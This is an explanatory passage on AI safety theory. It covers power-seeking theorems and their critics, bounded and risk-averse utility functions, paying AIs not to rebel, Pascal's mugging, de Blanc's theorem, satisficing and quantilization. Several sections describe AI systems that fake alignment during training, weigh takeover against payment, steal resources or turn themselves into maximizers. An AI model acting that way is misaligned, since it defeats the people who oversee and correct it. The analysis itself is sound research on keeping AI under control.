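Turner has changed his mind about how much the original theorem shows. In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) inferred from the theorems that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", because most goals conflict with human goals. He later decided that optimal policies are a misleading starting point for thinking about AI alignment. He also thinks the 2019 paper mistakenly treats reward as what a trained agent tries to get, when such an agent need not care about reward at all. He still thinks the later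 work is informative about agents that choose by results, such as how many diamonds a decision would produce. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he also dismisses many of the classic arguments for AI catastrophe as vague analogies.

### The Dreamland objection

Thorstad thinks the counting itself is flawed. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move freely within but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has 1,000 states and replaces A at the fork. A very patient agent could then end up in any of 1,002 places, and 99.8% of random goals favour Dreamland.

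If the theorem predicts how agents behave, designers can make them safe by giving them a Dreamland to go to. If it doesn't, perhaps because an intelligent agent would notice that the dream states are much alike, then the number of states is also a poor way to predict whether an agent would accept shutdown.

A defender can reply that only differences relevant to the agent's goal should count. If a machine's goal is to calculate pi, it makes no difference which sheep it counts, so all of Dreamland is one option, while the outside world offers many outcomes that differ in how many digits the machine calculates. This reply seems right for machines that people build to get things done. But the reply assumes that the goal concerns the outside world, and the theorem was supposed to work without any knowledge of the goal.

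Thorstad also questions whether permuted values are relevant to any actual agent. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. These numbers can be rearranged in 24 ways, 18 of which give a crime the highest value. But it isn't luck that he prefers to help her, because people don't get their values by shuffling a list. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the proportion of permutations that favour a crime without making him any more dangerous. He expects much the same of an intelligent machine that can learn values and trains in reasonably well-chosen environments.

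This is his most damaging objection, and a defender has to answer it with facts about training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes an argument of that kind that does not rely on random goals. Suppose a system in training already has a broad goal that its developers did not intend. It would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalize bad behaviour. This would earn it high reward, which would reinforce the goal that led it to behave well. After training, it could seek power more directly. The argument depends on the system acquiring such a goal and understanding that people are supervising it.

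Thorstad doubts that such extreme goals will emerge. He notes that a system that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned but won't overthrow anyone. To illustrate, he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model's answer was no, because its purpose would be to save lives. This is good evidence that the model can interpret such an instruction as people intend it, but much weaker evidence of what a system would do when pursuing a goal over a long period without anyone questioning it.

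An agent could also avoid shutdown without disempowering humanity, for example by keeping a backup copy. Turner and colleagues use "power" to mean only the ability to achieve one's own goals, which is as useful to an agent that wants to save the whales as to one that wants to make paperclips.

Whether one agent's power threatens anyone else's depends on what the agents want. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the example of friends who order a pizza together and are so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. If the friends wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person's power would come at least partly from the others having less. None of the theorems establishes when this happens.

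### Random desires about whole worlds

The agent that Gallow sends to fetch milk as soon as possible has no use for extra resources, but one example can't show how common such goals are. Gallow therefore draws an agent's desires at random over whole possible worlds, where a world is a complete way for things to turn out. A number $D(W)$ measures how well the world $W$ satisfies the agent. Three conditions define a random draw:

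- The expected value of $D(W)$ is the same for every world.
- Values a given distance above that average are as likely as values the same distance below it.
- Learning how much the agent likes some worlds reveals nothing about how much it likes the others.

Gallow proves that, given any two acts, an agent with random desires is as likely to prefer one as the other. Inverting the agent's desires, so that a world 3 points above average becomes one 3 points below, reverses its preference between the two acts, and the inverted desires are as likely as the originals. An agent with random desires that can either seize a power station or plant a garden is therefore as likely to prefer the garden as the power station.

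With more than two acts, some can be likelier than others. But if each world can follow from only one of the acts, an act's chance of being chosen from a menu of $n$ has a lower limit:

$$P(\text{the agent chooses } A)\;\geq\;\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}.$$

The act $A$ has to beat $n-1$ other acts. It beats each with probability 1/2, and beating some of them makes it, if anything, more likely to beat the rest. Its probability of beating them all is therefore at least 25% with three acts and at least 12.5% with four. With 21 acts the minimum is less than one in a million, so the result does not rule out very strong biases when there are many acts to choose from.

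Gallow's 50% is consistent with the two thirds that Turner and colleagues get, because the figures measure different probabilities. The fork offers three complete plans, which end at A, B or C. Any one plan has a 50% chance of beating any other, but there is a two-thirds chance that the best plan begins by going right, because two of the three do. Gallow reaches the same conclusion, and counts a preference for acts that allow more choices later as one of three biases that random desires produce.

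Gallow illustrates the bias with a game in which an agent can either take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes and the agent's desires are random, the probability that it waits on the first day is 90%. This holds whether the agent picks a whole plan and sticks to it or decides each day based on what it expects to do later.

An agent can be biased towards having more choices without being biased towards staying alive. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with safety, so an agent with random desires that sticks to its plans will probably pull the trigger. The example depends on treating death as just another outcome that the agent may like, but we have to treat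 it that way if we know nothing about the agent's desires.

Another of Gallow's biases favours acts that leave less to chance. It requires the further assumption that the desires follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the same spread for every world. The agent's expected utility for an act $A$ then varies across random desires in proportion to

$$\|P_A\|=\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

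where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world $W$ if the agent performs $A$. An act with a certain result scores 1. An act with four equally likely results scores 1/2, because good and bad surprises partly cancel. Suppose the agent has one act of the first kind and two of the second. The certain act is then the best with a probability of about 40%, and each of the others with about 30%. Its wider spread also makes it the likeliest to be the worst. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources leaves less to chance, and suspects that improving one's own intelligence leaves more, since the agent can't foresee what it would then decide.

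The remaining bias is towards keeping one's present desires. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list but finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence. The biases Gallow finds are also modest. For example, someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still very unlikely to choose it.

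### Small worlds and grand worlds

Whether a random agent can ever object to having more options depends on how much detail a world contains. Gallow calls a decision "small-world" if two different acts could lead to the same world, and "grand-world" if they could not, for example because each world includes a record of what the agent did.

Suppose an agent can enter either a room that has only tea or a room where it can choose tea or coffee. The table compares the two descriptions, assuming independent random desires in both.

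| | Small worlds | Grand worlds |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent may care about | The drink | The drink and the room |
| It strictly prefers the room with a choice | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| It is indifferent | 1/2 | 0 |
| It strictly prefers the room with only tea | 0 | 1/3 |

In small worlds, the room with a choice can't be worse than the room with only tea, because the agent can pick tea there too. In grand worlds, tea in one room and tea in the other are different outcomes, and the agent may prefer tea in the room without a choice. If the agent settles ties by tossing a coin, its overall chance of entering the room with a choice is 3/4 in small worlds and 2/3 in grand worlds.

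Gallow argues that real decisions are grand-world decisions. A machine that wants to calculate pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to gather atoms, and anyone who leaves this possibility out of a model is assuming something about the machine's desires.

That is fair, but a utility function is useful for prediction because it leaves most things out, and grand worlds remove that advantage. In Gallow's model, learning that an agent loves a world with a billion paperclips does not help predict whether it would like a world with a billion and one. Few goals that people would recognize work like that. If a utility function counts paperclips, digits or operations, the values it gives to different worlds are closely related, and energy usually helps to bring about all the best ones. Gallow's results are a strong objection to the view that intelligence alone makes an agent gather resources,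 but they apply much less to a machine with a goal that someone could state in a sentence.

### Three grades of convergence

Tarsney uses a weaker notion of randomness than Gallow. His agents maximize expected utility over a finite set of outcomes. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely, no range of utility functions has zero probability, and the agent almost certainly cares about something. He does not assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent. He then defines three grades of convergence according to how a random agent chooses between two options:

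- Weak: it is at least as likely to choose the option with more power.
- Strict: it is more likely to choose the option with more power.
- Absolute: it chooses the option with more power with probability 1.

Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. He gives four precise definitions of "wider", each with its own grade.

| What the better option offers | Grade |
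|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, plus some others | Strict |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction | Absolute |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, plus some others | Weak |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction | Strict |

Suppose an agent can choose between two options, each of which leads to one of three outcomes. The first gives each outcome a probability of 1/3. The second lets the agent raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and splits the rest evenly between the other two. Whatever the agent wants, it does better with the second option, unless it values all three outcomes equally. It will also accept some risk to get that option. If it values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0, the second option is worth 1/2 instead of 1/3, so the agent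 would accept up to a one-in-three chance of getting nothing in order to have it.

Extra lotteries do not always help in this way. Suppose one option gives outcomes X, Y and Z probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second option contains a copy of the first with X and Y swapped, plus a lottery that shifts more probability from X to Y. Agents that prefer X to Y take the first option and agents that prefer Y to X take the second, so a random agent is equally likely to choose either.

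Tarsney argues that survival, information and all-purpose resources often count as power in one of the stronger senses. A living agent can usually produce the same outcome as a dead one by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Free information never removes an option, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power may raise its chance of success at almost anything. He admits that real choices rarely fit these definitions, since nearly every action rules out some option.

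Gallow objected that power is trivially useful if it means an ability to achieve one's ends that requires no sacrifice, just as birthday candles are if they require none. Tarsney replies that his results also show when an agent would make a sacrifice or take a risk to gain power. He accepts that no goal is absolutely convergent if an agent might dislike the very act of seeking power. But he expects the weaker grades of convergence to hold, because someone who knows nothing about an agent should think it as likely to like power as to dislike it. The two-room example supports this, since the agent still enters the room with a choice more often than not when it may care about the room itself.

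### Why power can't rank every option

It would be convenient to have a single measure of power that predicted the likelier choice in every case. Tarsney proves that there isn't one, by comparing two options over $n$ outcomes:

- Veto: the agent rules out one outcome, and the others each have probability $1/(n-1)$.
- Boost: the agent picks one outcome to have probability $3/(n+2)$, and the others each have probability $1/(n+2)$.

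Suppose there are ten outcomes. An easily pleased agent values nine of them at 1 and one at 0, while a hard-to-please agent values one at 1 and nine at 0.

| Agent | Expected utility of Veto | Expected utility of Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easily pleased agent wants to avoid its one bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent wants to secure its one good outcome. If almost all random agents are easily pleased, a random agent is more likely to choose Veto, and if almost all are hard to please, it is more likely to choose Boost. We don't need to know which outcome is special to an agent to predict this. Both cases fit Tarsney's definition of randomness, so any measure that ranked one option above the other would give the wrong prediction in one of them.

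The difficulty mostly disappears when an agent could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can have a higher expected utility, whatever the agent wants. Near-absolute power is almost as good, because slightly changing the probabilities an agent can achieve changes its expected utility only slightly.

How much an agent would risk for absolute power still depends on its goal. Suppose all ten outcomes are equally likely if the agent does nothing, and a failed attempt leads to an outcome worth 0. Doing nothing is worth 0.1 to the hard-to-please agent and 0.9 to the easily pleased one. The hard-to-please agent therefore makes the attempt if its chance of success is above 10%, while the easily pleased agent needs a chance above 90%.

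Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be a better guide to what an agent will do when the agent has a good chance of controlling nearly everything. In a world like the present, even the most powerful people can't come close to that much control and trying to gain it is dangerous, so an agent might well prefer not to try.

### Which disagreements come from the models

Gallow's 50% applies to whole plans, while Turner and colleagues' two thirds applies to first steps. Whether an agent can turn down a free option depends on whether its goal may refer to how it got there. Whether Dreamland looks attractive or pointless depends on whether a thousand ways of counting sheep are treated as a thousand outcomes or one. More evidence about AI systems would not change these mathematical results, but it could show which model fits a particular system.

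Thorstad and the defenders of the theorems disagree mostly about which goals training produces, a factual question that no definition of a random goal can settle. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and says it is unclear whether they will be hard to align. But he notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be "more than enough to worry about".

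Knowing a little about an agent's goal improves the prediction far more than a better theorem about random goals could. To predict whether an agent will gather resources, we need to know roughly whether it cares about the outside world, whether it always prefers more of what it wants, and how satisfied it would be if it did nothing. The machine that maximizes computation cares about the total amount of computation in the outside world, always prefers a larger total, and is about as hard to satisfy as an agent can be, because all the matter on Earth could supply only a tiny fraction of the operations it might obtain elsewhere.

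## Does an upper limit on utility limit what the agent takes?

A designer might try to make an agent easier to satisfy by giving it a goal it can finish. Suppose a machine's utility is 1 if at least a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. Once a million exist, more paperclips add no utility, so the machine seems to have no further use for steel or electricity.

### Why the machine keeps checking

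In a footnote to his 2012 paper, Bostrom argued that such a machine might go on gathering resources anyway. His example is an agent that has to make 32 paperclips but can never be certain it has succeeded, since it may have miscounted or its sensors may be faulty. Its expected utility is the probability that it has met the target. If that probability is 0.999, and another round of checks and repairs would raise it to 0.9999, the round adds 0.0009 to expected utility. The next round, to 0.99999, adds 0.00009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, and nothing else the machine could do would raise its expected utility. *Superintelligence 12*, a chapter summary of Bostrom's 2014 book, gives the same argument for ten paperclips and calls the result "infrastructure profusion".

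Checking is useful only if the machine can act on a bad result. If the goal is *at least* a million paperclips, making spares may remove doubt using fewer resources than checking. If the goal were exactly a million, spares would make the machine miss it, and the machine would have to keep recounting.

Bostrom's argument applies only if gathering resources has "no relevant cost" to the agent. Suppose the designer subtracts a small amount of utility for each round of checks, and each round cuts the agent's remaining doubt by 90%.

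| Probability of success before and after the round | Gain | Worth a cost of 10⁻⁶? | Worth a cost of 10⁻¹²? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 → 0.9999 | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | Yes | Yes |
| 0.9999 → 0.99999 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| 0.99999 → 0.999999 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 0.999999 → 0.9999999 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | No | Yes |

The machine stops after three rounds if each round subtracts 10⁻⁶ from its utility, and after nine if each subtracts 10⁻¹². Any fixed subtraction, however small, eventually exceeds the gain from another round.

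The machine may still take a lot before it stops if doubt is hard to remove. Suppose that spending $R$ units of resources reduces the doubt to $0.001/(1+R)$ and that each unit costs $c$. The machine then maximizes

$$1-\frac{0.001}{1+R}-cR,$$

which is highest when $1+R=\sqrt{0.001/c}$. With $c=10^{-9}$ it takes about 1,000 units, and with $c=10^{-15}$ about a million. A designer who sets the cost too low could therefore still lose a great deal to the checking.

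If the utility function includes no such penalty, the only drawbacks are practical ones, such as the risk that a new factory damages the paperclips. Bostrom expects gathering resources in space to become easier as technology improves. An agent would need to build only one self-replicating probe to gradually colonize much of the observable universe. Even an agent that cares only about its home planet could use resources from the rest of the universe to make better plans for the planet and defend it more strongly.

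### Bounded is not the same as easily satisfied

A bounded utility function has a value that no outcome can exceed. The paperclip function is bounded, and a small amount of steel brings the machine very close to the maximum. But some bounded functions reach their maximum only when the agent has all the resources within reach. If $R$ is the agent's share of those resources, $U=R$ can never exceed 1, yet an agent with that function always wants a larger share.

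In her talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon considers agents that value copies of a particular genome, up to a limit of $n$ copies. Each agent can have a trillionth of the universe for certain or a 10% chance of all of it. If $n$ is small, a trillionth of the universe is enough for all $n$ copies, so the agent takes the certain share. If $n$ is the number of copies that would fill the universe, the gamble is worth a hundred billion times as much as the certain share, even though the agent's utility function is still bounded.

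Such choices depend on how quickly utility levels off. For example, an agent might have to choose between a guaranteed 1% of all resources and a gamble with a 5% chance of getting everything and a 95% chance of getting nothing.

| Utility function | Certain 1% | 5% chance of everything | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $U=R$ | 0.01 | 0.05 | Gamble |
| $U=1-e^{-100R}$ | 0.63 | 0.05 | Certain share |

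The second agent is risk-averse over resources because each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. It would gamble its 1% only if its chance of success were above 63%. It would prefer a certain 0.052% of all resources to the 5% chance of everything.

Yet the second agent's utility never stops rising. It is 0.63 with 1% of all resources, 0.993 with 5% and 0.99995 with 10%. The agent would take the rest if it could do so without giving up or risking anything. A utility function that levels off only limits how much the agent will give up or risk for more resources.

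### Paying an agent not to rebel

These examples suggest that people could strike deals with a dangerous agent. According to the abstract of Shulman's *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), an AI that might defeat humanity, but could not be confident of doing so, has less reason to fight than Omohundro suggests. It would weigh the expected utility of cooperating against that of an attack that could succeed or fail. Shulman therefore proposes building systems whose demands people can satisfy with few resources, and making credible promises to satisfy them.

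The philosophers William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley work out how small the payments could be in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). Suppose an AI believes that a rebellion would succeed with probability $p$, and that people would keep a promise to pay it with probability $q$. It gets nothing if the rebellion fails or people break the promise. They recommend training AIs towards the utility function $u(w)=1-e^{-\alpha w}$, where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it avoids risk. However large the prize for rebelling, the AI cooperates if the payment is more than

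$$x=\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{q}{q-p}.$$

With $\alpha=0.01$, $p=0.5$ and $q=0.51$, a payment of $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, that equals about ten cents a day. The table compares this AI with three others, assuming a successful rebellion is worth $10³⁰.

| Utility function | Payment needed to prevent a rebellion |
|---|---|
| $w$ | 98% of the $10³⁰ |
| $\ln(1+w)$ | About 26% of the $10³⁰ |
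| $1-e^{-0.000001w}$ | About $3.9 million |
| $1-e^{-0.01w}$ | About $394 |

The logarithm makes an agent risk-averse, but it has no upper limit, so a larger prize always requires a larger payment. The last two functions are bounded, and the payments they require would barely change if the prize were $10³⁰⁰. MacAskill and Thornley give this as a reason to prefer a bounded function. Another reason is that an agent with their function makes the same choices however rich it is, so being paid doesn't make it more willing to take risks.

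Preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe seems a little silly. But making the AI even more cautious could lead it to steal small amounts. With $\alpha=1$, it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, because $10 already brings it close to its maximum utility. With $\alpha=0.01$, it would cooperate.

### Objections to relying on deals

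No payment is enough if the AI thinks a rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as people are to pay. Salamon noted the same limit and added that human society may be too unstable to keep long-term promises. MacAskill and Thornley accept that deals may fail with extremely powerful AIs. They hope to first buy safety research and confessions of unwanted goals from weaker AIs.

In the online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a critic objects that taking over may eventually be the most reliable way for an AI to get even cheap things. Thornley replies that a salary worth $800 already gives the example AI a utility of 0.9997, so it would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97%. That figure assumes the salary is certain. If the AI thought there was a 10% chance of losing it, a 90% chance of success would be enough. Another critic doubts that deals are the best use of the early period,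 because a failed takeover attempt would convince more people of the danger than a confession researchers had paid for. Thornley answers that getting that evidence would mean risking a successful takeover.

An AI may also have several goals, only some of them easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends granting an AI's cheap wishes as long as nobody catches it behaving dangerously, but warns that this could leave its more ambitious goals determining its behaviour. For example, suppose an agent's utility is $0.9(1-e^{-100R})+0.1R$, where $R$ is its share of all resources. With only the first term, the agent would gamble 10% of all resources for everything only if it had at least a 99.995% chance of success. Adding the linear term lowers that threshold to 91%, because once the first term is near its maximum, nearly all the utility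 the agent can still gain comes from the second.

The utility function that MacAskill and Thornley recommend has an upper limit but no lower one. In one of their examples, an AI's score is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones, and its utility is $1-e^{-0.01p}$ for a score of $p$. Two thousand red paperclips give a utility of about −485 million, while no number of blue ones can raise it above 1. The AI would therefore give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. MacAskill and Thornley warn that an AI with this attitude to human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a worse fate. They advise companies not to combine their function with a goal of maximizing welfare without constraints.

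An AI that fears a catastrophe may still prefer cooperating to rebelling, because a payment can make the catastrophe less bad. Suppose there is a 20% chance of 2,000 red paperclips, which a successful rebellion would prevent. If the AI rebels, with a 50% chance of success, a 10% chance of the full catastrophe remains. If it cooperates, there is a 9.8% chance of the full catastrophe and a 10.2% chance of the same catastrophe offset by a payment of 394 blue paperclips. For this AI, the payment removes about 98% of the harm, so cooperating is slightly better.

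Whether training can produce a stable aversion to risk is still uncertain. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training language models of 9 to 31 billion parameters on a described character made them risk-averse in situations unlike those in training. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the risk premium of Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is the share of a gamble's average value they would give up for certainty. It rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to about 15% at $10 million. The trend is in the direction MacAskill and Thornley want, but it shows little about how a model would respond to a real chance of taking over the world.

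### When utility has no upper limit

A machine that values every extra operation equally has no reason to turn down enormous gambles. The St Petersburg problem, a puzzle from the eighteenth century, shows what can go wrong. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss $n$, the machine wins $2^n$ operations. The expected prize is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2^n}\,2^n=1+1+1+\dots,$$

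which is infinite. The machine should therefore give up any finite number of operations to play once, even though it has a 50% chance of winning only two.

A utility function that grows more and more slowly can solve this version. If utility is the logarithm of the prize, the game is worth as much as a guaranteed four operations. But the problem returns if the prizes grow faster. With a prize of $e^{2^n}$ operations, the logarithm is $2^n$ and the expected utility is infinite again. Only a bounded function keeps the expected utility finite for every list of prizes.

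Another solution is that nobody can provide the largest prizes. Lloyd, and separately Krauss and Starkman, put limits of about 10¹²⁰ on different measures of the computation possible in the observable universe. If no prize can exceed 10¹²⁰ operations, the original game is worth only about 400 operations. Each doubling of the largest prize adds one operation to the game's value, so the value stays small even if the limit is enormous.

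This solution requires the machine to be certain of the limit. In 2007, Yudkowsky described Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for a little money and promises a vast reward for agreeing or threatens vast harm for refusing. Suppose the stranger asks the machine for everything it owns and promises 10²⁰⁰ operations by means of unknown physics. If the machine gives this a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, the offer has an expected value of 10¹⁵⁰ operations, far more than the 10¹²⁰ it could hope for otherwise. The machine could refuse such offers if the probability it assigned fell at least as fast as the promised number rose, but it would have to do this for every hypothesis it can consider.

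A bounded utility function doesn't always prevent the mistake. If Salamon's agent wants up to 10²⁰⁰ copies of its genome, its utility has an upper limit far beyond anything the known universe could supply. She points out that even a 10⁻²⁰ chance of strange physics, such as a wormhole to vast resources, could dominate its plans. The agent might not need the whole universe to pursue that chance, though, because extra matter may do little to improve its physics experiments. It could be quite cautious with its existing resources and still stake its whole future on a wormhole.

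### De Blanc's theorem

In 2009 the mathematician Peter de Blanc proved that, for a very open-minded agent, probabilities cannot always fall fast enough. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* considers an agent that repeatedly acts and receives a perception from an unknown environment. His theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The agent gives some probability above zero to every environment that a computer program could simulate. There is also a computable way to find a positive lower bound on each of these probabilities.
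- Its utility depends only on its complete sequence of perceptions.
- The utility function has no upper limit, and a program can find finite strings of perceptions that guarantee utility above any chosen number. Every computable function without an upper limit meets this condition.

Under these assumptions, every policy has infinite or undefined expected utility. If the function also has no lower limit, and a program can find strings that guarantee utility below any chosen number, the expected utility is always undefined.

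The proof uses the fact that a short program can print an enormous number. Let $B(n)$ be the largest number printed by any of the first $n$ programs that finish. No computable function can stay above $B(n)$ for ever. For each $n$, de Blanc constructs an environment $q_n$ that runs the program with the largest output and then gives the agent perceptions worth at least $B(n)$. Because $q_n$ has a simple recipe, its probability is at least $1/f(n)$ for some computable function $f$. But $B(n)$ is at least $f(n)$ infinitely often, so

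$$P(q_n)\,U(q_n)\;\geq\;\frac{B(n)}{f(n)}\;\geq\;1\quad\text{for infinitely many } n.$$

A sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1 cannot settle on a finite value.

Evidence doesn't solve the problem, because De Blanc's environments begin by reproducing everything the agent has seen so far, so no observation can rule them out. Comparing only the differences between policies probably fails too. It might let the agent ignore these environments, since they provide the same perceptions whatever it does, but other simple environments give a vast reward only to an agent that turns left, and others only to one that turns right.

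De Blanc suggests several ways to keep expected utility finite. The agent could consider fewer environments, or its utility could depend on something other than its perceptions. An uncomputable utility function can also work. His example is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's perceptions, which has no upper limit but has a finite expected value. He thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution, since it guarantees a finite expected utility.

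### Can a finite universe rescue the agent?

De Blanc's theorem applies to a machine whose utility is the number of operations recorded in a log it can read, as long as the log's final total is finite in every possible history. For the machine whose goal is to compute as much as possible, utility is instead the number of operations that computers actually perform. Its perceptions may not reveal that number, so the theorem doesn't settle what happens to that machine.

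Much the same difficulty arises even if the machine is almost certain that the universe allows at most 10¹²⁰ operations, but gives a probability of, say, 10⁻²⁰ to a universe where computation can continue forever. If a plan has any chance of producing infinitely many operations there, its expected utility is infinite. A plan with a 99% chance of succeeding in the infinite universe scores the same as one with a 1% chance, so the machine has no basis for choosing between them. Ordinary observations may make the infinite universe less likely, but cannot reduce its probability to exactly zero.

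The designer could add a rule that the machine must choose the plan most likely to produce infinitely many operations. The machine could then choose between plans, but it would give up any finite amount of computation for the slightest increase in that chance. It might use the whole observable universe to search for new physics and never run the calculations its builders expected.

An upper limit on the number of operations that count towards utility avoids infinite expected utilities, as discounting can, but the machine's behaviour depends on how high the limit is. If the machine counts only the first 10¹³⁰ operations, a one-in-100,000 chance of a universe that allows that many has an expected utility of 10¹²⁵, which is still 100,000 times the utility of filling the known universe with computers. If it counts only the first 10³⁰, computers made from a small amount of matter could reach the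 limit, and exotic physics would only make success slightly more certain. The machine would still keep checking that it had succeeded unless its utility function also penalised the use of resources.

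## Can an agent be built to pursue its goal only moderately?

An agent with a bounded utility function still takes the best action it can find. A designer who wants more moderate behaviour can change how the agent chooses, so that it settles for less than the best action, or penalise it for the disruption it causes while pursuing its goal.

### Settling for good enough

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon described people as searching until they find a good enough option, which he called satisficing. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, give the example of a house buyer who might set separate minimum standards for price, floor size and location, and who can lower a standard and keep looking if no house passes. They argue that satisficing usually does worse than maximizing when the agent knows every option and all the probabilities, but that it can do better when nobody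 can work out the best option, as in chess.

A satisficer is attractive for AI safety because it can stop. An agent whose goal is an expected nine paperclips meets that goal once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. Unlike a machine that maximizes its chance of reaching a target, it then has no reason to keep counting them.

The threshold applies to the expected number of paperclips, though, so a gamble can meet it even if it will almost certainly produce none. For example, a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of ten. A maximizer whose utility stopped rising at nine paperclips would refuse that gamble if it could simply make nine.

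The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong raised a more serious problem in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). On average, a maximizer achieves at least as much as a satisficer with the same abilities and utility function, unless others punish it for being a maximizer. So if a satisficer has a plan that meets its threshold, giving that plan to a maximizer would also meet it. For a machine that can rewrite its own software, turning itself into a maximizer may be the easiest way to meet the threshold.

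A reader of Armstrong's post gave an example in which the satisficer has to change. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips and enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can refuse to get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so the game is worth (8 + 9)/2, or 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximizer would refuse the nine and get ten, which makes the game worth 9. Sally can therefore reach her threshold by becoming a maximizer before the toss. She could also commit to a complete plan in advance, but then she would be acting as a maximizer.

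Outside such cases, the argument shows only that a satisficer may build a maximizer. A threshold rules out plans that fall below it but doesn't determine which of the remaining plans the agent picks. For example, a machine that has to make one paperclip can press a button, or build a maximizer and then press the button. Its choice may depend on which plan it considers first.

Choosing at random among the acceptable plans doesn't make the agent cautious either. At the earlier fork, with one end state on the left and two on the right, a satisficer with a random goal is equally likely to end up in any of the three. It therefore goes right two thirds of the time, as a very patient maximizer does. This agrees with the results of *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

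A threshold can also be too high. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a learning agent that scores each action by multiplying the share of past trials in which it chose that action by the action's average result minus the threshold. Suppose the average result is 0.6 for action A and 0.7 for action B. The agent has estimated both averages accurately and has chosen A in 80% of its trials.

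| Threshold | Score of A | Score of B | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 | Stays with A |
| 0.65 | −0.04 | 0.01 | Moves to B and stays there |
| 0.9 | −0.24 | −0.04 | Moves to B, then keeps switching |

With the lowest threshold, the agent never switches to B, the better action. With the highest, each trial of B adds weight to B's shortfall, so the agent eventually returns to A. It chooses B about 60% of the time and never settles on either action, as the paper finds generally for thresholds that are too high.

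*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* proposes replacing the minimum with a target value for the expected amount of something, which the agent tries to hit. If one plan makes four paperclips and another makes 14, an agent with a target of nine can toss a fair coin between them. It can't simply hand its job to a maximizer that makes billions, because that would overshoot the target. But a one-in-a-billion chance of nine billion paperclips also has an expected value of nine, so the designer needs further rules to exclude dangerous gambles.

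### Sampling from trusted actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more exact rule called quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. The designer first chooses a trusted distribution of actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one of them at random. With $q=0.1$, it picks from the best 10% of what a person might do.

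Let $P_0(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the trusted distribution and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. Actions below the cutoff have $Q(a)=0$. Actions above it keep their relative probabilities, scaled up so that the total is one, which gives $Q(a)=P_0(a)/q$. Actions exactly on the cutoff share the remaining probability, which *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides in proportion to $P_0$. So no action is more than $1/q$ times as likely under the quantilizer as under the trusted distribution.

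Now let $c(a)$ be the harm that action $a$ does, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying each probability by the harm and adding up gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\leq\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a P_0(a)\,c(a).$$

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful or why. Suppose a person would cause a disaster one time in 10,000. With $q=0.01$, the quantilizer would cause it at most 100 times as often, or one time in 100. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous action is in the top 1%. A maximizer would cause the disaster every time if a disastrous action had the highest score.

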